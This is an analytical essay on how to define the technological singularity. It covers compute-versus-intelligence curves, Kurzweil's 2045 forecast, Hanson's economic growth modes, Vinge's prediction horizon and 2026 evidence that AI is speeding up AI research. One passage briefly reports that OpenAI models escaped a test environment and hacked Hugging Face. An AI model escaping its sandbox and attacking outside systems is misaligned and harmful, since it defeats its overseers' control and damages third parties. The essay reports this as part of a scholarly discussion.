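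Curve A gains one point for every tenfold increase in computing power. If agents design and make their own chips, and this feedback makes computing power grow hyperbolically, as 10^22/(1 − t/10) with t in years, the first point takes nine years, the second 11 months, the third 33 days and the fourth about three days. Intelligence grows explosively over time, but the slope of M(C) is 1 throughout, so there is no singularity under the compute-based definition.

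Suppose people design and make all the chips, AI contributes nothing to research, and computing power grows fourfold a year, or by 0.6 factors of ten. On curve B, intelligence then rises by 0.6 points a year up to 10^24 operations and by 11.4 points a year on the steep stretch. This is a singularity under the compute-based definition, even though there is no feedback. The new agents might well speed up research, but the curve doesn't imply that they will. People could forbid it, or the agents might not be able to design chips.

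A third case is a software explosion at fixed computing power. The slope of M doesn't affect this case because the agents don't move along the horizontal axis.

### Whether ideas become too hard to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the easy improvements are made first, machines will face harder problems as they become more intelligent.

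The same figure can be put into Solomonoff's series. Over 40 years, density doubled about 20 times and research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling took about 18^(1/20), or 1.16 times, as much work as the last. If AI researchers double their speed each time, each doubling takes 1.16/2 = 0.58 times as long as the one before, and the series adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. Ideas in this field became much harder to find, but in this calculation the difficulty grew much too slowly to prevent an explosion. The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that faster thinking speeds up all of the work, including experiments and building factories.

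Thorstad also raises that problem in discussing bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of research instantly but the remaining 10% still goes at human speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. A full explosion then requires AI to speed up the last 10% as well. But *Dynamics* notes that a fixed tenfold speed-up would still compress a decade of progress into each year.

He also argues that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. M(C) would then look like curve A, but the example of self-made chips shows that curve A still allows an explosion over time. The objection is much stronger if linear gains in ability also fail to speed up research.

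Walsh objects that the argument for an explosion confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to improve one's ability to do it. A program can become very good at translation without learning anything about how to build translation programs. This is a good objection to inferring an explosion from high test scores. It has less force against AI systems trained specifically to do AI research, although such systems may be good at only part of the job. Walsh adds that infinitely many improvements can have a finite sum. If the first gain is half the starting level and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never more than doubles. The math is right, but neither this example nor Chalmers's 10% establishes how fast gains will actually shrink, or whether they will.

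Yudkowsky describes Hanson as accepting that the economy could speed up but rejecting the idea that one system could get far ahead of everyone else. In this view, progress would still depend on contributions from the whole world. Yudkowsky replies that an AI able to improve itself quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, wouldn't need those contributions. The disagreement is partly about how long each round of improvement would take, since outsiders have more opportunity to contribute and catch up when a round takes years.

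### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks studying research from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data on performance, staffing and training computation, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain this. They tentatively guess that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

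The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

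Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes perhaps ten times as much labour. Algorithms are only one source of capability, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up itself is uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress with the same experimental hardware takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold.

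Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's very uncertain figure, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions. Counts of code are also weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

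An explosion requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve. If the pace stayed at double, growth would still be exponential, with half the doubling time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), adds that the team observed no strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against the acceleration fading immediately, but it covers a short period and a small part of the curve.

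Using METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

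Much of that forecast doesn't depend on an explosion. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's fuller model, which includes further feedback, gives a median of February 2027 if it has to match the 1.7-fold figure. The feedback matters more after that point, when AI would be doing nearly all the research.

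Measurements of AI on everyday research tasks are less dramatic. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its own researchers use AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google with those implied by METR's benchmark trend for models of the same ability. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by the trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google measured. Naam adds that the gap is growing, which suggests that benchmark progress only partly carries over to real research.

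People also still do much of the work of choosing what to study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and OpenAI expects other bottlenecks to make overall progress lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. METR has tested this kind of judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. If judgment stays at human speed, it is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, and gains in coding will speed up research less and less.

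These studies mostly measure how much faster work gets done, but *Dynamics* implies that the time between generations is at least as important. The paper suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long each round of pretraining and reinforcement learning takes. If those times stopped shrinking while models kept improving, growth could still be very fast but would not lead to a literal singularity.

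## Defining the singularity by the pace of change

The most famous date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a definition based on how fast technology changes. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Computing power matters in this definition because it drives the change. Kurzweil's charts plot computing power against date, whereas a graph of M(C) plots intelligence against computing power.

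### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology improves exponentially. In 2005 he estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every year. He also expected the doubling time to shrink, because better computers attract more money for research.

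Kurzweil estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in fundamental technical approach, doubles every decade for technology as a whole. The rate would then grow 1,024-fold (2^10) in a century, so he expects about 1,000 times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. But under exponential growth this ratio is the same for any two successive centuries, so Kurzweil needs a further rule to date the singularity.

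### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil's rule compares computers with brains. In *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), he estimates that 10^16 calculations per second are enough to match the functions of one human brain. Rounding the world's population up to 10^10 gives 10^26 calculations per second for all living people.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the argument. By the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computation. Each year's new computers then supply

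(10^12 / 10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second,

as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, so the same budget buys a billion times as much as all human brains. Kurzweil thinks the change in the early 2030s is not yet profound enough to count as the singularity, so he sets the date at 2045.

AI Impacts sees no clear reason for choosing a factor of a billion. That factor might give the latest date by which something disruptive should have happened, but producing the equivalent of all human brains every year could already be disruptive. Kurzweil also writes that the singularity comes when progress is too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, but he doesn't show that this requires a factor of a billion.

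The calculation also assumes that intelligence is proportional to computing power, which the compute-based definition does not. On curve A, a billionfold increase in computing power adds only nine points to maximum intelligence, even if one agent has all of it. Kurzweil does accept that hardware is not enough without software. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. The capable software that arrived in the 2020s came instead from training language models on text.

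In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2045 as the date of the singularity and 2029 as the date when a machine will pass for human in typed conversation. But he now describes the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and expand their intelligence millions of times over. In 2005 he thought technology was just reaching the "knee" of the curve, but in 2024 he wrote that the curve had begun to steepen sharply in the early 2020s.

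The new book also gives a slower doubling time for computing power per dollar, about 16 months. In 2023, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, compared with 262,000 times if it had doubled every year. The original calculation requires much faster doubling. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil's dates leave about 13 years for them, or one every five months. At 16 months each, they would take 40 years and end in the early 2070s. He allows that $1,000 might buy up to a thousand times more computing power in the early 2030s, but that would bring the date forward only to about 2059.

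Higher spending could make up much of the difference. Emberson estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a billionfold increase would take about 17 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson measures the pace of change by how long the world economy takes to double. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, divides human history into three eras of roughly steady exponential growth. He uses population as a substitute for economic output for foragers.

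| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60-fold |

Hanson calls each switch between eras a singularity. The growth rate jumps at each switch, whereas in a single exponential it stays constant. The compute-based definition needs a similar jump in how fast M(C) grows with C, but Hanson's jumps are in how fast output grows over time.

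If another switch resembled the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast, and the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's essay gives a week to a month, which fits better with the model he prefers in an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). There he treats the industrial transition as still under way and estimates that the doubling time will eventually fall to 6.3 years. The next era's doubling time would then be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

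That precision depends on the model. The paper also fits a simple sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for the preferred model. But under this sum, the possible doubling times for the next era range from less than three weeks to four years. A hyperbola fits much worse, with an average error of 10%, and it goes to infinity in 2004.

Hanson thinks only an innovation that affects nearly everything could cause such a switch. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he looks for something that could replace human labour. His favoured candidate is brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain. Factories could produce emulated workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows. A faster-growing economy would also put more resources into improving computers.

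This forecast doesn't require machines to become more intelligent than people. If M(C) rose gradually to the human level and then stayed flat, the economy could still start doubling every month as firms copied human-level machine workers. That would be a singularity in Hanson's sense without any onset in M(C). Conversely, a sharp rise in M(C) would leave the economy's growth rate unchanged if nobody put the new agents to work.

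The historical evidence for another switch is weak. Two earlier switches are a small sample, and Hanson's data consist of 54 estimates, only two of which are for the period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thinks the data are so bad that sophisticated statistics may be no more informative than verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether the long history of acceleration or the more recent stagnation is the better guide.

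The date is just as uncertain. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the industrial era should already have ended. Hanson instead compares the industrial era with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and gets a date of around 2075. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called the essay's published opening a bit too bold, because his draft had said only that another discontinuity "may" come.

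### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil thinks progress has accelerated smoothly since life began. He supports this with charts that plot, on logarithmic axes, the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the earlier one happened. The points lie close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

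The choice of milestones can produce such a line. Suppose a historian who knows the recent past in more detail picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on, which make a straight line whatever else happened. The milestones also crowd together towards the date when the historian makes the list, which is why Kelly could imagine Franklin finding a singularity due in 1800.

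Kurzweil replies that his own selection doesn't matter, because fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan show the same trend. Modis, despite being a critic, combined events from such lists into 28 clusters and found the same trend. Using many lists removes the quirks of individual authors but not a bias they share, and modern authors probably all divide the recent past more finely than earlier periods.

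Data that don't depend on choosing milestones are better evidence. Kurzweil's 2024 chart of computing power per dollar shows roughly exponential growth from 1939 to 2023. But Hanson found that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of acceleration. Computers improved enormously in those years, so exponential progress in computing doesn't guarantee that economic growth will speed up.

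Critics also doubt that exponential growth will last. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) describes the singularity as exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion, and considers the story simple and wrong. Modis expects growth to follow an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling is hard to detect early, because on the standard S-curve a quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original percentage rate.

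Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies level off, but argues that new ones replace them. Computing power per dollar was already growing exponentially before the transistor, and he expects the trend to continue after transistors reach their physical limits. The history of computing supports his argument, although a successor to the transistor may not arrive in time. His forecast for 2045 requires only two more decades of growth, so a limit reached after that would not affect it.

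### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Some leaders of AI companies now apply the term "singularity" to the present. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He relies mainly on the pace of change, describing a singularity that happens "bit by bit" along a smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That description fits any point on an exponential, so it gives no reason to think that a takeoff started in 2025 rather than 1995.

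As evidence, Altman reports that scientists say they are two or three times as productive as before AI, and that AI tools already help to build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) interpreted his event horizon as the point when AI begins to improve itself. Altman doesn't define it that way, and he acknowledges that using AI as a tool is different from having AI rewrite its own code without people.

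In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as AI gaining the ability to improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, as AI surpassing humans. Neither report quotes Altman defining the singularity or giving a measurement. He said only that the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch had come.

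Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the hack. Musk didn't say which definition he meant. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself as well as escape control. The models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. This objection counts against defining the singularity by loss of control, but it doesn't address whether technology is changing faster.

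Clark gave the clearest definition in his IMF speech, describing the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He quoted Vinge in support. His evidence from 2026 includes AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also reported that Anthropic's researchers write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, though Anthropic says this kind of measure overstates productivity.

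These examples show that AI can do work at the frontier of several sciences. They don't measure how fast science as a whole is advancing, and Clark expects the general speed-up to come in the next few years. If his definition requires that speed-up, his evidence better supports a forecast that the singularity is about to begin than his claim that it has already begun.

Altman has since been more cautious, saying on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He described full recursive self-improvement as a step that developers have not yet taken and may need to limit. Being on the eve of the singularity is compatible with having passed an event horizon in 2025, since a traveller falling into a black hole crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity. It is harder to reconcile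 with being in the singularity in July, unless he meant something different by the word.

His evidence in December was mostly predictions, such as that AI would design nanobots and space elevators and end the common cold. He also argued for limiting how far AI surpasses people in intelligence, so that people can still understand and predict the future.

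## Defining the singularity by superhuman intelligence and the limit of prediction

Altman hopes that people can still predict the future if AI doesn't surpass them by too much. This hope reflects an older idea. In 1993 Vinge argued that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than any human, and that people's models of the future would then fail. He treated these as a single event, but either could happen without the other. Machines could surpass people and still do roughly what people expect, and a war or an epidemic could make the future unpredictable without any superhuman mind.

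### Vinge's case for superhuman minds

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network of computers and their users, in people with very close links to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. All but the last depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge extended that trend and concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to those dates seventeen years later.

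A hardware trend shows at most when computers will be powerful enough, and even that date was uncertain. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case, Vinge wrote, the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years, by 2007. A ten-billionfold gap takes 50 years, until 2042, well after Vinge's last date. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that the first intelligent machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

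In 1998 Vinge described the obstacle to the singularity that he then found most likely, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. It states that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Vinge offered it as part of a scenario in which the singularity never happens, and admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness. Still, the rule implies that M(C) has the shape of curve A.

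Curve A doesn't rule out superhuman machines, because a logarithm grows without limit. If the human level is 30 points, curve A reaches it at 10^30 operations. At fourfold annual growth from 10^26 operations, that takes 6.6 years. Murphy's Counterpoint therefore prevents superhuman intelligence only if hardware also stops improving. Vinge's 1993 essay describes how that could happen. Chips become so complex that engineers need better software to design them, and without it the hardware trend levels off.

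### A threshold that needs no sharp rise

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* defines a weak singularity as the point when machines become more intelligent than people. Growth before that point can be linear or even slower. The term "weak singularity" is easy to confuse with Vinge's "weak superhumanity", which means a mind of human quality that runs much faster.

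A weak singularity requires no sharp rise in M(C). If the human level is 27 points, curve A crosses it at 10^27 operations, although its slope is 1 throughout. On curve B, the crossing coincides with the sharp rise only if the human level is between 22 and 60 points. If it is 21, machines surpass people at 10^23 operations, before the sharp rise begins, and if it is 61, they do so at 10^27 operations, after it ends.

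One clear advantage of the threshold over the compute-based definition is that rescaling the intelligence score can't move it. People who rank machines and humans the same way will agree on whether a machine has crossed the threshold, even if they disagree about the size of the gap.

They may not agree on the ranking, though, and then the date can vary widely. The 2020 paper illustrates its model by using processor speed as the measure of intelligence. It puts the human brain at 10^19 operations per second, a median estimate, and the supercomputer Summit at 10^17. If speeds double every 18 months, computers close that gap in about ten years. But the paper also cites estimates for the brain that range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. By the lowest estimate, Summit was already more than 3,000 times as fast as the brain, and by the highest, computers would need 40 years to catch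 up. Since Summit was plainly not more intelligent than a person, processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence here.

Yudkowsky's question about bare definitions also applies here: what follows from crossing the human level? In the paper's model, AI takes over from human engineers at that point, and growth changes from exponential to hyperbolic. With the median figures, AI's level of development goes to infinity about 2.2 years later. This would make the human level a natural threshold, but the paper allows that AI might become better than people at designing AI before it matches them in general. The important threshold would then be surpassing people at AI design, and superhuman intelligence in general could arrive without changing the pace of growth.

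### Machines that are ahead in some fields and behind in others

A single human level of intelligence makes sense only if machines surpass people in everything at about the same time. Vinge (2007) set the strictest possible standard in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* by requiring creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By this standard, the singularity has not happened if people are still ahead in even one field.

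Current AI's abilities are very uneven. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude. But AI models did badly when METR had them design AI evaluations. Under Vinge's standard, their poor performance at this task counts for more than the proof, and machines have not crossed the threshold.

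Even within mathematics, it isn't obvious how to classify the proof. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof compares a mathematician and a machine working together with mathematicians working alone, rather than a machine with a human, and shows that the pair can do what no mathematician had done alone.

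A strict standard also places the singularity late. If a machine first met it in 2030, machines would have been ahead of people in chess for 33 years and in many other fields for some time, and most of the consequences might already have happened. A standard based on average ability would place the singularity earlier, but it would require deciding how much chess counts relative to mathematics or cooking. Choosing one decisive field, such as AI design, avoids the weighting and gives a reason to care about the threshold, but it turns the definition into a condition for self-improvement.

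In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) accepted that the singularity might have no clear date. He contrasted a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, with a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". Machines that surpass people in one field after another produce this kind of debate, so the threshold definition gives a clear date only if the takeoff is hard.

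### Why Vinge expected prediction to fail

Vinge argues from evolution that people's models will fail. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. Humans can imagine the consequences of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines will run such simulations much faster than brains can. Vinge concludes that the coming change will be as great as the change from animals to humans, and that the old rules will no longer apply.

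This argument is mainly about speed, and faster progress shortens a forecaster's range without reducing it to nothing. If someone can foresee ten years of progress at the present pace, the same foresight would cover less than four days at a thousand times that pace. Long-term planning would be very difficult, but the forecaster would still know as much as before about each new invention.

Vinge therefore also needs a difference in kind, which he calls "strong superhumanity". He thinks that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He imagines that strongly superhuman minds will exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy parts of themselves and merge them with others. People who think in terms of separate, lasting individuals might then lack the concepts to describe what was happening.

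He also took evidence from his own profession. Science-fiction writers had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but by the early 1990s they felt that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable much sooner. Their difficulty is weak evidence about forecasting in general, because a novelist has to write characters whose thoughts and conversations make sense, while a forecaster may need to predict only a few facts about the world to be useful.

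Vinge stated the limit of prediction in stronger and weaker forms. In 2007 he wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. In 2005 he claimed only that what follows is less predictable than what came before, and in 1998 that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable". He took the mathematical metaphor to mean a place where a smooth, simple model stops working, and denied that anything has to become infinite.

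The weaker form is much more plausible, but it doesn't easily identify a particular point in time, because forecasts always get worse further into the future. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list message from July 1998, objects that the stronger claim requires a special time at which prediction becomes unusually difficult. A steady decline in predictability, like an exponential curve, has no abrupt change, so a prediction horizon requires either a sudden drop in predictability or a chosen cut-off.

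### The 1998 debate about unpredictability

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open debate followed on a mailing list. Vinge noticed that these commentators objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most critics in his earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence.

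One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separated Vinge's concept into verticality (progress so fast that its curve looks almost vertical), superintelligence and unpredictability. Bostrom thought Vinge believed in all three but had not made clear which belonged to the definition. If progress became vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict a good deal, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or Vinge had just been wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this a question about words, but one that people need to settle before they can argue about the substance.

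Bostrom wanted to leave unpredictability out of the definition. In *Re: Black Goo*, a 1997 mailing-list message, he proposed calling this unpredictability "the horizon", so that the word "singularity" would not discourage people from thinking further. In 1998 he added that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. This argument gives people a reason to hope they can know something about that world, but it doesn't show that they can.

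Bostrom's examples of possible predictions are better evidence. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to explain some of their behaviour. More detailed forecasts could start from the values that people choose for the first superintelligence. If they make no serious mistake in building it, it will have those values and arrange the world to suit them. But each forecast depends on its assumptions. A superintelligence will colonise space only if more matter and energy would serve its goals, and the forecast based on values fails if its makers make a serious mistake.

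The philosopher Max More questioned verticality instead. He didn't expect machines of human-level intelligence to produce superintelligence quickly, because people already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to raise it. But a program is much easier to copy and modify than a brain. His stronger argument is that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments, physical equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared. More therefore expected a "surge" rather than a singularity, with gradual effects on the world even if superintelligence itself appeared suddenly. People might still not understand a superintelligence, but a slower change would give them more time to correct their forecasts.

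The writer Damien Broderick reported a different three-way division by Sandberg. In a transcension, people become something beyond human. An inflexion point is where growth starts to slow down. A prediction horizon is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens. These need not coincide, since forecasters can see an inflexion point coming decades ahead, and a prediction horizon may reflect only the forecasters' ignorance. Sandberg considered transcension the most dangerous version, because people used it to end discussion, much as believers appeal to the will of God.

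### Whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that being less intelligent than another creature doesn't by itself prevent understanding it. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans can because they have general language. Humans also have sciences that deal with many kinds of minds. Even a crude computer program can represent almost any idea if someone explains it in enough detail. Hanson thought the future becomes gradually harder to predict, with no point beyond which prediction is impossible.

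The programmer Hal Finney made a related point in the open debate by comparing people to butterflies. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it treats any large animal as a possible threat and flies away, which works well enough against people with nets. This simple model succeeds because it covers only what matters to the butterfly. People might likewise make useful predictions about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything those minds think about.

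Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He also described a superhuman mind that would fit Hanson's view. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's but would draw on an enormously better intuition, supplied by unconscious processes. People could talk to it and follow its conclusions, even if neither they nor the mind could say where those conclusions came from.

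Hanson's argument shows what people could understand given enough time, but a prediction has to be made before the event. The Riemann proof illustrates the difference. It was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers check mathematical proofs, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Reading one line per second without a break would take 197 days. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed. Rubinstein (2026) discusses this version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading a proof is not the same as understanding it, but a hopelessly long argument can evidently become much shorter. This supports Hanson, except where people must act before the shorter version exists.

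### Limits that apply to every mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen found three hypotheses in Vinge's argument. The "Dominant AI" hypothesis is that machines will take control of every area where people care about being dominant. The "Incomprehensibility" hypothesis is that people can make no predictions after that happens. The "Defeatist" hypothesis is that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless.

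Nielsen doubted that AI would dominate everything, since very intelligent beings may not want to. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president, and humans and bacteria both have some claim to be the dominant species on Earth without competing for most of the same things. But his objection to the other hypotheses applies even if AI dominates. An uncertain prediction is still useful if it shows that some futures are more probable than others, as polls did before the American election of 1996. The claim that prediction would fail completely is very strong, because it means that people would have no reason to expect any possible future more than any other.

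Physics already rules out some futures. If special relativity is right, a superhuman mind that could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which Nielsen considers very unlikely. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles known since the 1920s. Researchers can therefore discover new limits on future technology without knowing how it will work. Computer science also sets limits, since no program on an ordinary computer can efficiently solve every case of Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a very short description of it.

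These limits refute the claim that people can predict nothing, but they leave most important questions open. People can know that no spacecraft will travel faster than light without knowing whether there will still be jobs or governments. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, since such forecasts are difficult even without superhuman minds.

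### Predicting the result but not the moves

The best defence of Vinge distinguishes predicting what an agent will achieve from predicting how it will achieve it. An amateur chess player with an Elo rating of 1500 will almost certainly lose to Komodo, the program rated 3358 in 2016. Under the Elo formula, the amateur would be expected to score about one point in every 44,000 games. But the amateur can't reliably predict Komodo's moves, because anyone who could work them out in the time available could play them and would be as strong as Komodo.

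Even if the amateur guesses each move correctly 60% of the time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.6^40, or about one in 750 million. The result of the game is still nearly certain, although the amateur can't predict the moves that lead to it. Similarly, Vinge's claim is reasonable if it is about the methods, inventions and strategies of superhuman minds, and Bostrom and Nielsen can still be right that people will be able to predict some of the results.

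Vinge came close to this distinction in his reply to Nielsen. He recalled having suggested that, after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people can state it and measure success objectively. Nielsen's examples persuaded him that there are exceptions. Subject to those exceptions, his suggestion is a prediction about results, not about the means of achieving them.

The defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to define the singularity by unpredictability. People can't predict every move of an equally strong opponent either, or every sentence of a friend, so this kind of unpredictability exists long before machines reach the human level. It increases as the other player gets stronger, with no special change when the players are equal.

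Chess also makes results unusually easy to predict, because the rules fix the goal and everyone knows them. If nobody knows what a superhuman mind wants, its ability makes it likely to achieve its goal, but nobody can predict what it will achieve. Results are also uncertain when superhuman minds compete with each other. For example, two copies of Komodo playing each other each have an expected score of 50%, however much better both play than the person watching.

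The shape of M(C) affects how much practice forecasters get. If computing power quadruples every year, it increases tenfold in about 1.7 years. On curve A, that adds one point to maximum intelligence, so people could test their predictions on machines slightly above the human level before facing much more intelligent ones. On the steep stretch of curve B, it adds 19 points, and a forecasting method that worked at the beginning might be useless by the end of that period.

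## Intelligence amplification: when the agent given computing power is a person

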